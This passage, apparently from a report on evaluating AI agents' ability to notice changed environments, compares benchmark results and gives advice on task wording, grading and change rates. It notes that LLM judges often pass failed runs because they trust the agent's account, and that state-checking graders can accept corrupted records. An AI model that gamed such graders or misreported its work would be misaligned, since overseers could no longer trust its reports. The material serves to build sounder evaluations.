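The GPT-5 scores come from Froger and colleagues, whose overall score of 42.1% is lower because it includes two more categories. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 results, and *SCLATE* (2026) gives the Sonnet 5 result. The harnesses differ, so the table isn't a strict ranking. A June 2026 copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has no entry later than September 2025, so it is out of date.

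Slow thinking explains much of GPT-5's zero for Time. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while it was thinking, it scored 34.4%.

Gaia2 is a weaker test of noticing because, by default, it notifies the agent of important events. On ToolMaze, a test of faulty tools, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed 67.3% of tasks when a tool failed temporarily with an error message, but 16.8% when the tool temporarily returned wrong results without one. This suggests that such notices make a large difference. Yang and colleagues' own system, DynaWeave, adds events to existing tasks and can announce an event fully, partly or not at all. A test builder could run the same event all three ways to measure whether an agent notices a change separately from how well it responds.

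### Cues that give the change away

Task wording can easily affect the result. In EnvOS, Opus 5 scored 10 out of 10 on the insurance task, where the instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval and may have prompted it to reread the policy. It scored 0 out of 16 on the clinic task, where the instructions had no such hint. The scores therefore don't show how often it rechecks without a cue.

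The instructions should be the same in every kind of episode. The change can leave traces, such as a pause or a new log entry, so the harness should change something irrelevant in the "unchanged" episodes. Kadu and colleagues did this by moving a different clinic session. The agent should start each episode with a fresh memory, or it may learn that half of its notes turn out wrong.

### Graders that trust the agent's account

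Language models used as judges often pass runs that failed, so the procedure relies on the recorded state. Froger and colleagues tested two graders on 450 runs that people had labelled. A language model judging alone agreed with the human labels on 72% of runs, and only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. A grader that compared each change the agent made with the expected changes agreed with the labels on 98%.

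Code that checks the state can be wrong too. Kadu and colleagues had another AI agent create 39 corrupted records to test their grading code. The grading code accepted 12 of them as clean, though the researchers dispute some of the expected verdicts. They also found 11 defects during development, 7 of which affected code that had already graded a model.

Yang and colleagues use three checks that a builder can copy. The new grader must give the same results as the original when the change is switched off. When the change is on, it must reject a solution to the old version of the task and accept one that accounts for the change.

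### Change rates unlike those in use

A test with changes in half of its episodes measures missed changes efficiently, but it can make constant checking look better than it is. Take the earlier costs of 600 minutes for a missed rollback and 20 for a check. If c is the share of episodes with a change and m is the share of changes the agent misses, the average cost per episode is

600cm + 20 × (checks per episode)

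In the test, half of the services change (c = 0.5), so an agent that never checks loses 300 minutes and one that always checks loses 20. If only 1% of services change in real use, the agent that never checks loses 6 minutes, while the one that always checks still loses 20. The two policies lose the same amount of time when c is about 3.3%. The builder should therefore report the miss rate and the time spent checking separately, so that others can apply their own change rate.

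This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same at both rates. An agent that learns from experience may check less often when changes are rare, so the builder should also run a longer test at a realistic rate.

The builder should also vary the delay between the agent's observation and the change, and include some delays as long as the real job. In EnvOS, the value changes soon after the agent has seen it, but service 4 might stay on the new database for a day before the rollback. By then, the agent may have summarized its original observation several times.
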